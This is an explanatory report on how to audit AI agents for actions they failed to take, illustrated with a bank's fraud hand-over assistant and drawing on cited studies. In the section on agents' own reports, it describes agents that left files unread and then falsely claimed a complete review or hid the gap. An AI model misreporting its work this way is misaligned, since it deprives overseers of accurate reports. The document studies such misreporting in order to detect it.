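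The researchers checked each piece of code in four stages. They first confirmed that it had no syntax errors and passed the available functional tests. A scanner then searched it for known dangerous patterns, and a scoring formula estimated how easily an attacker could exploit it. The formula added points when, for example, text from a user could reach a command that the computer would execute. In 252 cases, the code passed the first two stages but failed at least one security stage. The researchers reviewed these cases by hand and confirmed 170 silent failures.

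In 82 of the 170 (48.2%), the agent omitted a security measure the task called for. In another 52 it introduced a new weakness, and in 36 it attempted a defence that was too weak. In one task, the agent had to repair code that built a system command from user input. It limited the input length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The code passed its tests because they used only harmless inputs.

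Some agent programs divided the work among several models, with one as reviewer. These multi-agent programs accounted for 115 of the confirmed failures, and in 87 of those a reviewer had let the weakness through. In one case, the planning model forgot to restrict which files a user could open, and the coding model followed the plan. The reviewer approved the code because it matched the plan. The study included only failures that remained at the end, so it does not show how many others the reviewers caught.

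The 170 failures amount to 16.5% of the traces. Bai and colleagues chose tasks to find a wide range of failures, not to get a representative sample, so this figure is not a general miss rate.

The results may also undercount omissions, because both security stages mainly detect dangerous code that is present. The average risk score was 16.7 when the agent had kept a dangerous command, above the flagging threshold of 15, but only 5.8 when it had left out a whole security control. Most cases of a missing control must therefore have reached the human reviewers through the scanner alone, and any that triggered neither stage would not appear in the results.

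### The agent's own report may hide the gap

An auditor could find missed actions by reading an agent's closing message if that message listed everything the agent had left undone. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether such messages are reliable. They asked agents to review collections of files and report how they had scoped the review, in five scenarios that included a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and a decision on whether to release a payments service.

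The researchers ran 12 models 20 times on each of five scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of them, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own agent software, and each scenario's files were short enough to fit together in every model's context window. The test was staged, but nothing in it prevented the agents from reading everything.

The researchers used each agent's tool records to find out which files it had read. They counted a file as read if even one line that appeared nowhere else had reached the model. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). An automated judge then compared each agent's report with the list of unread files. The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each scenario to see whether incomplete reviews missed anything important.

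| The run | Number of runs | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some files unread, report claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Some files unread, report did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Some files unread, report admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Every file at least partly read | 366 | – | 32.4% |

An auditor who relied on the closing reports would have learned of only 152 of the 774 incomplete reviews. Searching for false claims would reveal more of the incomplete reviews for some models than for others. When Claude Opus 5 left files unread, it falsely claimed a complete review 59% of the time and disclosed the unread files the rest of the time. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, but in 65.9% it did not mention the unread files.

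The unread files mattered because agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents missed the most defects in the runs where they admitted a gap, so an honest report did not indicate thorough work, but it did tell the user that someone still had to check the rest.

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether delegating parts of the review to other agents helped. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, they either required or prohibited delegation. Agents that had to delegate covered more files. But when their reviews were still incomplete, they did not disclose this in 83% to 100% of reports, depending on the model.

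The 67.9% figure should not be applied to agents' work in general, since the researchers made the file collections large and complex partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. But their lenient standard also undercounts the behaviour, since the agent had read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of the runs that counted as covering every file.

Smyth and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. That figure is a share of the problems found, so it does not measure how often an ordinary session ends with a misleading report.

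### What the trace must hold

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three results when an auditor checks a rule against a record: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record cannot settle the matter. They show that if every relevant entry lacks a field the rule depends on, the record cannot settle the matter, however many events it contains. For example, a log may show that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the data that came back.

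Auditors should count such undecidable cases separately. Suppose the bank's assistant had 1,000 opportunities to hand over a fraud report, and the tool log is missing for 150 of them. Among the other 850, the assistant handed over 600 and missed 250. The miss rate is therefore between 25% and 40%. Reviewers who count every missing log as a miss will report 40%, and those who count none as a miss will report 25%.

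To recognise a miss and find its cause, reviewers need the following information.

The trace should include the list of tools and skills that the model received in that session, with their descriptions. If a trace shows no hand-over, the model may never have had the hand-over tool. A list of the tools the bank normally provides cannot rule this out, because a connection can fail in a single session. A vague description may also explain why the model did not open a skill.

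The record must include **the full text that went into the model**, including its instructions, earlier messages and anything that other software added or cut. In one of Wu's incidents, monitoring software had stored a warning in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. Thirty-six minutes later the user asked an unrelated question, and the model replied with instructions for dealing with the warning. A reviewer who saw only the question and the reply could not have explained why the model failed to answer.

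The trace should also identify which version of the instructions and rules was in force. When Wright and colleagues investigated the missing lead tests, the hospital's manual change log had no entry for the lead-test rule since 2006, and a fault in the automatic log made it impossible to reconstruct the order of the changes. They had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had contained.

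The record should include any reason the model gives for not acting. The meeting assistant Jarvis, for example, records a reason each time it stays silent. A bank could have its assistant write a short entry whenever it considers a hand-over and decides against it. Reviewers could then separate sessions in which the assistant judged a hand-over unnecessary from those in which it never considered one. The entry may point to the cause but doesn't prove it, because research on models' written reasoning has found that their explanations can omit what influenced the answer.

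The record should include **the resulting state of the outside system**. For the bank, this means recording whether a case reached the fraud team's queue, since a success message can be wrong. One scheduled job in Wu's assistant recorded that its call to the model had succeeded even when the call had failed, and a restart script reported success without checking that the system was running again. The record should also distinguish a check that found nothing from a check that could not run, because confusing the two prolonged the 60-day backup failure.

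An audit must count opportunities to act as well as actions. If the bank's hand-overs fall from 700 a month to 500, the assistant may be missing more fraud reports, or fewer customers may be reporting fraud. An auditor cannot tell which from the number of hand-overs alone. Wright and colleagues estimated the missing reminders from past trends, but that works only if the system once functioned properly, because a reminder that had never worked would have no normal level to compare with.

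The count of opportunities should come from a source that does not fail in the same cases as the action. If the hospital had counted its amiodarone patients by searching for code 40, it would have left out the same patients the broken reminder missed, and the two numbers would have matched. The bank would have a similar problem if it let the assistant label which of its own sessions were fraud reports. It could instead compare the number of sessions the assistant handed over with the number of customers who later disputed a charge by telephone.

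Even a detailed trace may not show whether a step never happened or the software failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems may need to record when each phase begins and ends, though they regard this as an open problem. If the log shows a fraud check starting and ending without a hand-over, that is evidence that the model missed the hand-over. If the check has no recorded end, that suggests a crash or a gap in the log.

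The record must also be protected from later changes. Nian and colleagues describe logs in which each entry carries a mathematical fingerprint that depends on the entry before it, so changes to an entry can be detected. They found that checking actions before execution and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. However, full traces contain a lot of private information, so operators must limit who can read them.

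### Planted sessions test the audit itself

When an audit reports no misses, the assistant may be working well or the audit may be broken. Wu found that 67 of the assistant's automated checks had run empty for months, and all of them had passed. The software looked for each check's code in one field of a file, but the code for these checks was in a field with a different name. Wu discovered this after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught and seeing that the check still passed.

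Auditors can do something similar with *planted sessions*, in which they know in advance that an action is due. A bank employee could use a test account to tell the assistant about a charge they did not make. Because the session passes through the live product, it tests whether the software records everything the auditors need and whether their filter marks the session as a possible opportunity. Huang and colleagues recommend a similar method for cloud networks, in which engineers send test traffic to measure what users would experience.

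The assistant may handle the planted report correctly, leaving no miss for reviewers to find. To test the reviewers, auditors can copy a real or planted trace and remove the hand-over and any later sign of it. They should mix these altered traces with some in which the hand-over occurred and some in which none was due. Otherwise, a reviewer who flags every session would get a perfect score.

To make sure their defects were a fair test, Smyth and colleagues first confirmed that a model could find each one when given only the relevant files, and that it no longer reported the defect once they had removed the problem. Planted sessions can be checked in a similar way. A person who knows the bank's rules should be able to identify the miss from the trace, and should find none in the version with the hand-over intact.

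The planted sessions also have to reach the people or models that judge the sessions. If the bank plants 20 sessions among 100,000 and its auditors draw 500 at random, they will usually draw none of the 20. The bank can instead place the altered traces directly among the sessions for review, without telling the reviewers which they are. It must then exclude them from the real miss rate and make sure that test reports do not freeze anyone's card or take up the fraud team's time.

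A few planted misses can reveal a serious fault in an audit but cannot establish that it is reliable. If reviewers find all ten planted misses, their true chance of finding a miss of that kind could still be as low as 74%, because reviewers with that chance would find all ten about 5% of the time. If they find 30 out of 30, that lower limit rises to about 90%.

Like ordinary tests, planted sessions cover only the misses that someone has thought of. Wu once tested the assistant's checks with 16 deliberate faults, ten that repeated known incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The checks caught all 16 only after Wu added new ones. That result covers only those 16 faults, and in the earlier look-back most of the causes lay in areas that no check had covered. Auditors therefore still need to read some sessions that no filter has selected, and to add a new planted session whenever they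 find an unexpected kind of miss.

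## How does an auditor decide that the model should have acted?

Auditors cannot tell from a trace alone, even a complete one, what the assistant should have done. Two reviewers who disagree about when a hand-over is due will count different numbers of misses in the same sessions. Auditors can avoid much of this disagreement by writing down, before they read any sessions, exactly when the action is due.

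### Writing the rule

An expected-action rule needs a condition, an action, a time limit, a list of exceptions and a statement of which information counts. The bank's rule for disputed payments might look like this.

| Part | The bank's rule |
|---|---|
| Condition | The customer says they did not make or authorise a payment, or still does not recognise it after the assistant has shown its date, amount and merchant. |
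| Action | Hand the case to the fraud team, so that it appears in the team's queue, and tell the customer. |
| Time limit | By the assistant's second reply after the condition first holds. |
| Exceptions | The fraud team already has an open case about this payment. The customer admits making the purchase and is complaining about the price or the goods. The customer recognises the payment before the time limit. |
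| Information | Only what the assistant had received by the time limit: its instructions, the customer's messages and the results of its tool calls. |

The condition should specify how much evidence is enough. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor that watches a learner's written work through a phone camera and can interrupt. It could point out a clear and important error after seeing it once, but it could help a stuck learner only if the same step stayed unresolved for a set time. Otherwise it had to wait, for example when the learner was still writing or had just received help. A pause alone did not count as being stuck. For the bank, one plain statement from the customer is enough, but a rule about customers who seem confused would need something like the tutor's waiting period.

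A time limit is more realistic than a single correct moment. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant for smart glasses that offers help without being asked, such as bus times when the wearer approaches a stop. Twenty people recorded 92 hours of daily life, then watched their recordings and marked when help would have been acceptable. These periods lasted 2.8 minutes on average, and the researchers counted help at any point during a marked period as correct. The bank's limit should depend on how quickly a thief could take more money.

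The last part of the rule keeps reviewers from blaming the assistant for something it could not have known. Doctors who review patients' records for missed diagnoses have the same problem. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* (Al-Mutairi, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) defines an error as a missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis on the available evidence, whether or not the patient came to harm. By the same standard, a fraud report the assistant missed counts as an error even if the customer phones the bank an hour later and loses nothing.

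### Five verdicts

With the rule in hand, a reviewer can usually choose one of four verdicts.

| | The action was due | The action was not due |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant acted** | Acted when due | Acted needlessly |
| **The assistant did not act** | Missed | Rightly did nothing |

Suppose a customer sees a payment to a shop in Lisbon and writes that they have never been there. The assistant explains how card disputes work, and the customer leaves. The condition held, no exception applied and no case reached the queue, so the verdict is *missed*.

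A second customer makes the same report, and the assistant hands over the case in its sixth reply. This is also a miss, because the deadline was the second reply. The reviewer should log this miss as late, since a slow handover usually does less harm than none and may have a different cause. The bank can then report how often the assistant acted in time and how often it acted at all.

A third customer asks about a payment of £9.99. The assistant shows the date, the amount and the name of a streaming company. The customer replies "hm, ok" and leaves. They may have remembered a subscription or given up. A reviewer with only four verdicts would have to guess, so the bank needs a fifth, *cannot tell*. The same session can still get a definite verdict under another rule. If the bank also expects the assistant to ask whether the customer recognises the payment, the assistant failed to ask.

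Medical reviewers already use this kind of verdict. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, two doctors rated from 1 to 7 whether someone had missed a diagnostic opportunity. A score of 5 or more meant an error, 2 or less meant no error, and 3 or 4 meant "unsure". They took unsure and disputed cases to senior colleagues. In the plan for *Missed diagnostic opportunities and English general practice*, reviewers instead record how confident they are in each finding.

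*Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* counted an error only when there was clear evidence of a missed opportunity. An auditor who does the same gets only a minimum number of misses, so doubtful cases need a separate count, as do sessions with missing logs.

Reviewers could also use "cannot tell" to avoid hard decisions, so they should give a reason each time they use it. If the trace is incomplete, engineers need to record more. If the customer's meaning was unclear, the assistant may need to ask more questions. If the rule does not cover the case, the auditors should rewrite the rule.

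### How sure must the assistant be?

The assistant often cannot know whether a payment is fraudulent. Whether it should hand over a doubtful case depends on how likely fraud is and how much harm each possible mistake would do.

Let *p* be the probability, given what the assistant knows, that the customer's case needs to be handed over to the fraud team. Let *C_needless* be how bad it is to hand over a case that did not need it, and *C_miss* how bad it is not to hand over one that did.

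If the assistant hands over the case, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C_needless*. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × *C_miss*. Handing over is cheaper when

*p* × *C_miss* > (1 − *p*) × *C_needless*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C_needless* / (*C_needless* + *C_miss*).

Suppose a needless hand-over does 1 unit of harm, by taking a few minutes of the fraud team's time, and a miss does 20. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 5%. If 100 customers each have a 10% chance of needing the fraud team, handing over all of them produces about 90 needless cases, or 90 units of harm. Handing over none produces about 10 misses, or 200 units. If the chance were 3%, handing over everyone would do 97 units of harm and handing over no one would do 60, so the assistant should do nothing.

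The bank can use past cases to decide which situations belong in the rule, so reviewers do not have to estimate *p* for every session. If 8% of customers who still do not recognise a payment after seeing its details turn out to be victims of fraud, the rule should cover every customer in that situation. The other 92% of these hand-overs will concern genuine payments that the customer had forgotten. Reviewers should still mark them as "acted when due", because the assistant made the right choice with the information it had.

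The calculation assumes that each case adds the same burden. If needless cases fill the queue and real victims have to wait, each additional one adds a greater burden, and the threshold should rise.

The assistant can also ask a question before deciding. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) introduces SpotMe, an assistant that watches someone explore data and chooses whether to stay silent, ask if they want help, or help directly. A language model chooses by weighing the strength of the evidence, the expected benefit, and the downsides of staying silent and of intervening.

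The bank could include asking the customer a question as an option in its calculation. Suppose a question costs 0.2 units and the customer's answer always settles the matter. Asking is then better than doing nothing when *p* is above 1%, and better than an immediate hand-over when *p* is below 80%. Some customers will ignore the question or answer wrongly, so the range in which asking is best will be narrower.

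### Who sets the costs?

A missed fraud report mostly costs the customer, while a needless hand-over mostly costs the bank. If the bank counted only its own costs, it would set the threshold too high. The fraud team's managers and the people accountable for customers' losses should therefore agree on the costs before the review starts, so that reviewers don't each apply their own estimates.

Rough estimates are enough. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a needless hand-over, the threshold for handing over is about 9%, and if it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is about 2%. For the customers with an 8% chance of fraud, the bank only has to decide whether a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a needless hand-over.

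Designers can also decide how serious each error is without saying so. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that offers help with quiz questions when a person's mouse movements or skin conductance suggest difficulty. The system adjusts its threshold for offering help after each question, lowering it by four steps if it offered no help and the person answered wrongly, and raising it by four steps if the person declined help and answered correctly. Equal steps treat the two errors as about equally serious, which may be reasonable for a quiz but would be a poor choice for fraud reports.

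When the help is mainly a convenience, users can reasonably set the limits themselves. Khan and colleagues had 16 people try SpotMe on a public dashboard about deaths involving the police. Seven let SpotMe help directly, four wanted it to ask first, and two wanted it to stay silent unless asked. The other three said it depended on the situation. One person who chose silence still wanted a warning if they completely misread the data.

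The participants could also read why SpotMe had stayed silent, and some understood its reasons but still disagreed with the decision. They had used it for only one session, so their preferences might change. Even so, a bank could let customers turn off spending tips and list that choice as an exception in the relevant rule. Whether fraud reports are handed over should not depend on customers' preferences.

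### When reviewers know how the session ended

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know it happened. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations* notes that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff called it the "knew-it-all-along" effect. *Outcome bias* is the related error of judging a decision by its result instead of the reasoning behind it.

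van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, measured outcome bias in 62 doctors who supervise trainees. The doctors read six cases in which a trainee settled on one diagnosis without considering another plausible one. For example, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia and did not test for a blood clot in the lung. Each case had two versions, identical except for the ending. In one the patient recovered, and in the other the trainee turned out to be wrong and the patient got worse. Each doctor saw three good endings and three bad ones.

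The doctors gave the trainees an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the case ended well and 5.25 when it ended badly. The pass mark was 6, so changing only the outcome moved the average score from a pass to a fail.

The bias would have been hard to find in the doctors' written reasons, because about 97% of their comments were about the trainee's decisions, not the result. When the doctors scored each case again after writing their comments, the scores did not change significantly, so asking reviewers to reflect on their verdicts is unlikely to be enough to correct the bias.

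A better remedy is for the bank's reviewers to read a session one message at a time, recording after each message whether a hand-over is due before they move on to the next. They could then read on to the time limit to check whether the assistant acted. The doctors in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* also read each record in chronological order, starting with what was known at admission. By contrast, the main reviewer in Al-Mutairi and colleagues' study could consult up to a year of later records, so hindsight may have influenced the verdicts even though the definition of an error ignored harm.

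Reviewers should also not know whether a session came from a complaint, since a complaint signals that something went wrong. They can look at the ending afterwards to decide how serious a miss was. To test these precautions, auditors can repeat the doctors' experiment by giving two groups of reviewers the same session with different endings and comparing their verdicts.

### Opportunities that build up over many turns

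Sometimes several messages together give the model reason to act when no single one would. For example, a customer mentions leaving a card in a restaurant. Ten minutes later they ask why their balance is so low, and then how to see payments made abroad. Each message has an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that someone else may be using the card.

The bank can cover such cases by specifying the warning signs and how many must appear in one session. The reviewer then notes the earliest message at which a hand-over could reasonably have been due and the message by which it clearly was. The time limit should run from the later message, so that failing to act on a hint does not count as a miss. If the signs never became clear enough, no hand-over was due.

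Reviewers should count a required hand-over as one opportunity, even though it remains due in every later message. Otherwise, one missed hand-over would count as several misses if the customer kept talking.

A rule may also need to state when the waiting period restarts. Kotalwar and colleagues measured how long a learner had gone without progress since their last meaningful step or the tutor's last help, whichever was later. Otherwise, a reviewer might count a miss when the tutor had just given a hint and was waiting for the learner to use it.

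### Users who never say what help they want

An assistant that is allowed to act without being asked will stay silent most of the time, and most of that silence may be right. In Kotalwar and colleagues' study, 40 adults worked on calculus problems for 35 minutes with the tutor that could interrupt. The tutor examined their work 5,047 times and chose to wait 96% of the time. It sent 167 unrequested messages, 157 about errors and only 10 to learners who were stuck. Eight learners received no unrequested messages.

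The 5,047 checks should not be counted as separate opportunities, because a tutor that checked twice as often would have recorded about twice as many waits without treating the learners any differently. Auditors should therefore give at most one "rightly did nothing" verdict per rule in each session.

The learners' opinions are only a rough guide to whether the tutor waited too often. Those who received unrequested messages mostly found them helpful and did not feel interrupted. But 12 of the 40 learners wanted the tutor to step in more, and 11 of those 12 had already received such messages. One learner wanted more hints when struggling, while another wanted to hear only about mistakes. The study does not establish how many of the waits were right. The eight learners who received no unrequested messages may have made no serious errors, or the tutor may have overlooked their errors.

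Asking users to mark when they wanted help also gives an incomplete answer. Yang and colleagues counted their assistant's help as a false detection if it came outside the periods participants had marked. Some of that help was plainly unwanted, such as price comparisons for cheap everyday goods. But participants had also left some moments unmarked when help was acceptable. For example, someone might not mark that they want a reminder to stand up, yet find the reminder reasonable when it appears.

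Such a reminder is welcome but optional, so its absence is not a miss, even if users would accept it when they saw it. If acting and not acting would both have been acceptable, reviewers should count the case as neither a miss nor a needless action.

Another method is to ask people straight away whether they needed help. Liu and colleagues had 32 people answer general-knowledge questions and asked them this after each one. The system's predictions matched people's answers 61% of the time with the intended rule for adjusting its threshold, 43% with that rule reversed, and 48% with random changes to the threshold. Tossing a coin would match 50% on average.

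With the intended rule, the system also missed fewer needs, an average of 21% per person compared with 44% and 43% with the other two rules. This may be partly because it offered help more often, about 14 times per 20 questions compared with about 11 with each of the others, although that difference was not statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues also used two standards for when someone needed help. The system adjusted its threshold according to whether people answered correctly, while the researchers judged its predictions by whether people said they had needed help. Someone who is confidently wrong needs help by the first standard but not by the second.

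The right standard for the bank depends on the action. Customers know best whether they wanted spending tips, so the bank could ask a sample of them after their sessions. But a customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to move their savings will probably say they need no warning. The rule for fraud warnings should therefore depend on signs in the conversation, such as a stranger's instruction to move money to a "safe account".

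### When reviewers disagree

Two reviewers should independently judge some of the same sessions, say 100, and decide whether the assistant missed a hand-over in each. The bank can then see how much a verdict depends on who gives it.

| | Reviewer B: missed | Reviewer B: not missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: missed** | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| **Reviewer A: not missed** | 4 | 82 | 86 |
| **Total** | 12 | 88 | 100 |

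Reviewers A and B agree on 90 sessions, but because most sessions contain no miss, they would often agree even if each assigned the same verdicts to sessions at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this chance agreement. Reviewer A finds a miss in 14% of sessions and Reviewer B in 12%, so by chance both would find one in 0.14 × 0.12, or about 1.7%, of sessions. Both would find none in 0.86 × 0.88, or about 75.7%. The agreement expected by chance is therefore about 77.4%.

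Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

(0.90 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.56.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The moderate kappa here reflects a real problem, because at least one reviewer found a miss in 18 sessions, but the reviewers agreed on only 8 of those.

Kappa also depends on how common misses are. If both reviewers had found a miss in one session, each alone had found misses in five others, and neither had found any in the remaining 89, they would still agree on 90% of sessions, but kappa would be only 0.11. The bank should therefore publish the full table and avoid comparing kappas from samples with very different shares of misses.

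Small samples also make kappa uncertain. In van Sassen and colleagues' study, two doctors sorted the written comments into categories, with kappas from 0.52 to 0.74, which the researchers called moderate to substantial. The plausible range for the lowest kappa was 0.21 to 0.83.

More training may not resolve the disagreement. In earlier work by members of Al-Mutairi's team, doctors reached only fair agreement on diagnostic errors despite extensive training. The team then developed a form with 11 specific questions, such as whether someone had failed to act on alarm symptoms, followed by an overall judgement on a six-point scale. One doctor used it on 389 records that at least two others had already judged. The doctor flagged 71% of the 129 records previously judged to contain an error and 10% of the 260 judged not to, which implies a kappa of about 0.62. Some of the earlier verdicts may be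 mistaken, so the doctor may have been right in some of the cases where they differed.

The bank's reviewers could answer similarly narrow questions. Did the customer deny making the payment? Had the assistant already shown the payment details? Did an exception apply? Did a case reach the queue in time? If two reviewers reach different verdicts, their answers will show which questions they disagreed on.

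They can then use the disagreements to improve the rule. Kotalwar and colleagues had three people label 39 of the tutor's messages independently, discuss their differences, rewrite the definitions and label the same messages again. The three then labelled 155 new messages, and their agreement on these was 0.80 for what the tutor did and 0.92 for what learners asked for, on a scale similar to kappa that allows for more than two reviewers. These reviewers were describing messages, which is probably easier than deciding whether silence was a mistake. But testing agreement on new messages matters for any audit, because people who have just discussed a set of cases will naturally agree on them.

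A third reviewer can settle the remaining disputes, but the bank should keep the original verdicts to measure disagreement. Two reviewers who both know how a session ended may make the same mistake, so high agreement does not prove that the verdicts are right. The bank should deal with these problems before it uses human verdicts to test an automated judge.

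## Which sessions should be sampled, and how many?

If the bank's reviewers drew 500 of the month's 100,000 sessions at random, they would expect to find about five fraud reports and one or two missed hand-overs. More than a fifth of such samples would contain no missed hand-overs. To estimate the 30% miss rate to within five percentage points, they would need about 320 fraud reports, which means reading about 32,000 sessions.

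A company can review that many sessions if a model does the reading. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, drew user messages uniformly from ChatGPT's traffic and analysed about 1.3 million conversations with automated judges. That was enough to measure an unwanted behaviour that occurred about 35 times per 100,000 responses. Most of the behaviours they counted were wrongful actions, such as producing forbidden content, rather than omissions. A bank that relies on human reviewers needs a sample with far more fraud reports than a uniform one would contain.

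### Complaints and error logs

Most missed hand-overs don't lead to a complaint, an error or a low rating, so reviewers who read only sessions that ended in one of these will overlook most of the misses. Suppose 12 of the bank's 300 neglected customers complain. Reviewers who read every complaint will find 12 misses and have no way of knowing about the other 288. If the bank then adds a feedback button, complaints may double even though the assistant behaves as before.

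*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing service, directly estimates each day what share of views went to content that breaks its rules. These estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. Similarly, drug regulators' guidance advises against estimating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports by doctors and patients, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

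Complaints are still worth reading, since each may reveal a kind of miss that nobody had thought of. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a practical guide to testing AI products, lists negative feedback as one of several ways to pick traces, alongside unusual values, such as a very long response time, and a classifier that flags likely failures. Each method misses some problems. A classifier, for example, favours the kinds it can already detect. The guide therefore recommends including some randomly chosen traces in every batch.

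It also suggests starting with about 100 varied traces and continuing until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure. That is a sensible way to find common problems, but 100 random sessions would include one of the bank's missed hand-overs only about a quarter of the time. And if someone picks the traces for variety, the share that contain a miss can't be used to estimate the share for the whole month.

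### A screen and two samples

The bank can learn more from the same reading time by dividing the sessions before it samples them. A simple filter, called a *screen*, marks sessions that are likely to contain fraud reports. It might look for phrases such as "not my payment", a request to see recent transactions, or both. Reviewers then read a random sample of the marked sessions, where most of the fraud reports should be, and a random sample of the unmarked sessions, to find reports the screen missed.

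To estimate the month's misses, they scale up each sample to the size of its group and add the results:

estimated total misses = the sum over groups of *N* × *m* / *n*,

where *N* is the number of sessions in the group, *n* the number the reviewers read and *m* the number of misses they found. Suppose the screen marks 3,000 sessions and the reviewers get these results.

| Group | Sessions (*N*) | Read (*n*) | Misses found (*m*) | Estimated misses |
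|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 3,000 | 600 | 54 | 270 |
| Unmarked | 97,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 270 misses, but both figures in the last column are uncertain. For the marked group, the plausible range is about 210 to 330. The unmarked group could contain up to about 290 misses at 95% confidence, even though none were found in 1,000 sessions. The screen may have caught anywhere from fewer than half of the misses to all of them.

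Reading more of the marked sessions would not help much. Reading all 3,000 would take five times as much work and reveal nothing more about the 97,000 unmarked sessions. Suppose that, of the 300 actual misses in the made-up example, 270 are in the marked group and 30 are in the unmarked group. A sample of 1,000 unmarked sessions would contain none of those 30 about 73% of the time. The unmarked group would contain a tenth of the misses but account for about three-quarters of the variance, the usual measure of how much the estimated total would differ between samples.

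Even so, with these figures, a uniform sample would need about 7,200 sessions to match the precision that the two samples achieve with 1,600.

The same formula estimates the number of opportunities, which the bank needs for the miss rate. Suppose the reviewers found 180 fraud reports among the 600 marked sessions and one among the 1,000 unmarked sessions, which the assistant had handed over. The formula then gives an estimated 900 reports in the marked group and 97 in the unmarked group, for a total of 997. The estimated miss rate is 270 misses out of 997 opportunities, or 27%.

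Simply pooling the two samples would overstate the number of misses. Together they contain 54 misses in 1,600 sessions, or 3.4%, and applying that rate to the whole month would give nearly 3,400 misses, more than ten times the true number. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running real conversations, combines a random sample of user messages with messages selected because they seemed likely to depend on memory. Its documentation warns that a rate computed from both together describes neither the traffic nor the selected messages, and it reports traffic rates from the random sample alone.

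*RealCompanion* also shows a limit of screening. In the random sample, 3.4% of messages referred back to something much earlier, but the researchers could not predict from a message and its surroundings whether replying to it would require memory. Fraud reports are easier to screen for because customers tend to describe fraud in similar words. If the expected action were recalling something the customer mentioned weeks earlier, the screen would probably miss many opportunities, and reviewers would need a much larger unmarked sample.

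Researchers in other fields use similar designs. In *Accuracy of the Whooley questions and the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale*, midwives asked pregnant women a few screening questions about depression. The researchers planned to give full interviews to 54% of the women whose answers suggested depression and 6% of the others. When fewer women than expected screened positive, they changed the plan to 300 interviews in each group, selecting one in six of the women who had screened negative. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used AI scanners to look for faults in benchmarks for AI agents. The plan was for people to check 25 flagged transcripts and 25 unflagged ones from each benchmark.

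In all these designs, *N* should include only the sessions that reviewers could have drawn. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so their rates do not cover those conversations. If the bank excludes some sessions for privacy, its estimate will not cover those sessions either.

### When a sample contains no misses

The limit of 290 comes from a short calculation. Suppose a share *p* of the unmarked sessions contain a miss. A randomly chosen session then has no miss with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independently chosen sessions all have none with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely this becomes. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which the probability falls to 5%:

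(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05,

so

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 1,000 sessions this gives 0.299%, or 290 out of 97,000. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the general formula for small medical trials in which no patient has had a particular side effect. The 0.05 changes with the confidence level.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is close to 3/*n*. This simpler approximation is called the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

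| Unmarked sessions read, with no misses found | Exact upper limit | Rule of three | Misses still possible among 97,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 2,863 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 964 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 290 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 97 |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% | 29 |

The bank can use the table to choose a sample size. If it can tolerate up to about 100 undetected misses a month, 3,000 unmarked sessions are enough, provided none of them contains a miss. Reducing the limit to 30 would take nearly 10,000 sessions. Finding one miss in a sample of 1,000 would add 97 to the estimated total and raise the upper limit for the unmarked group from 290 to about 460.

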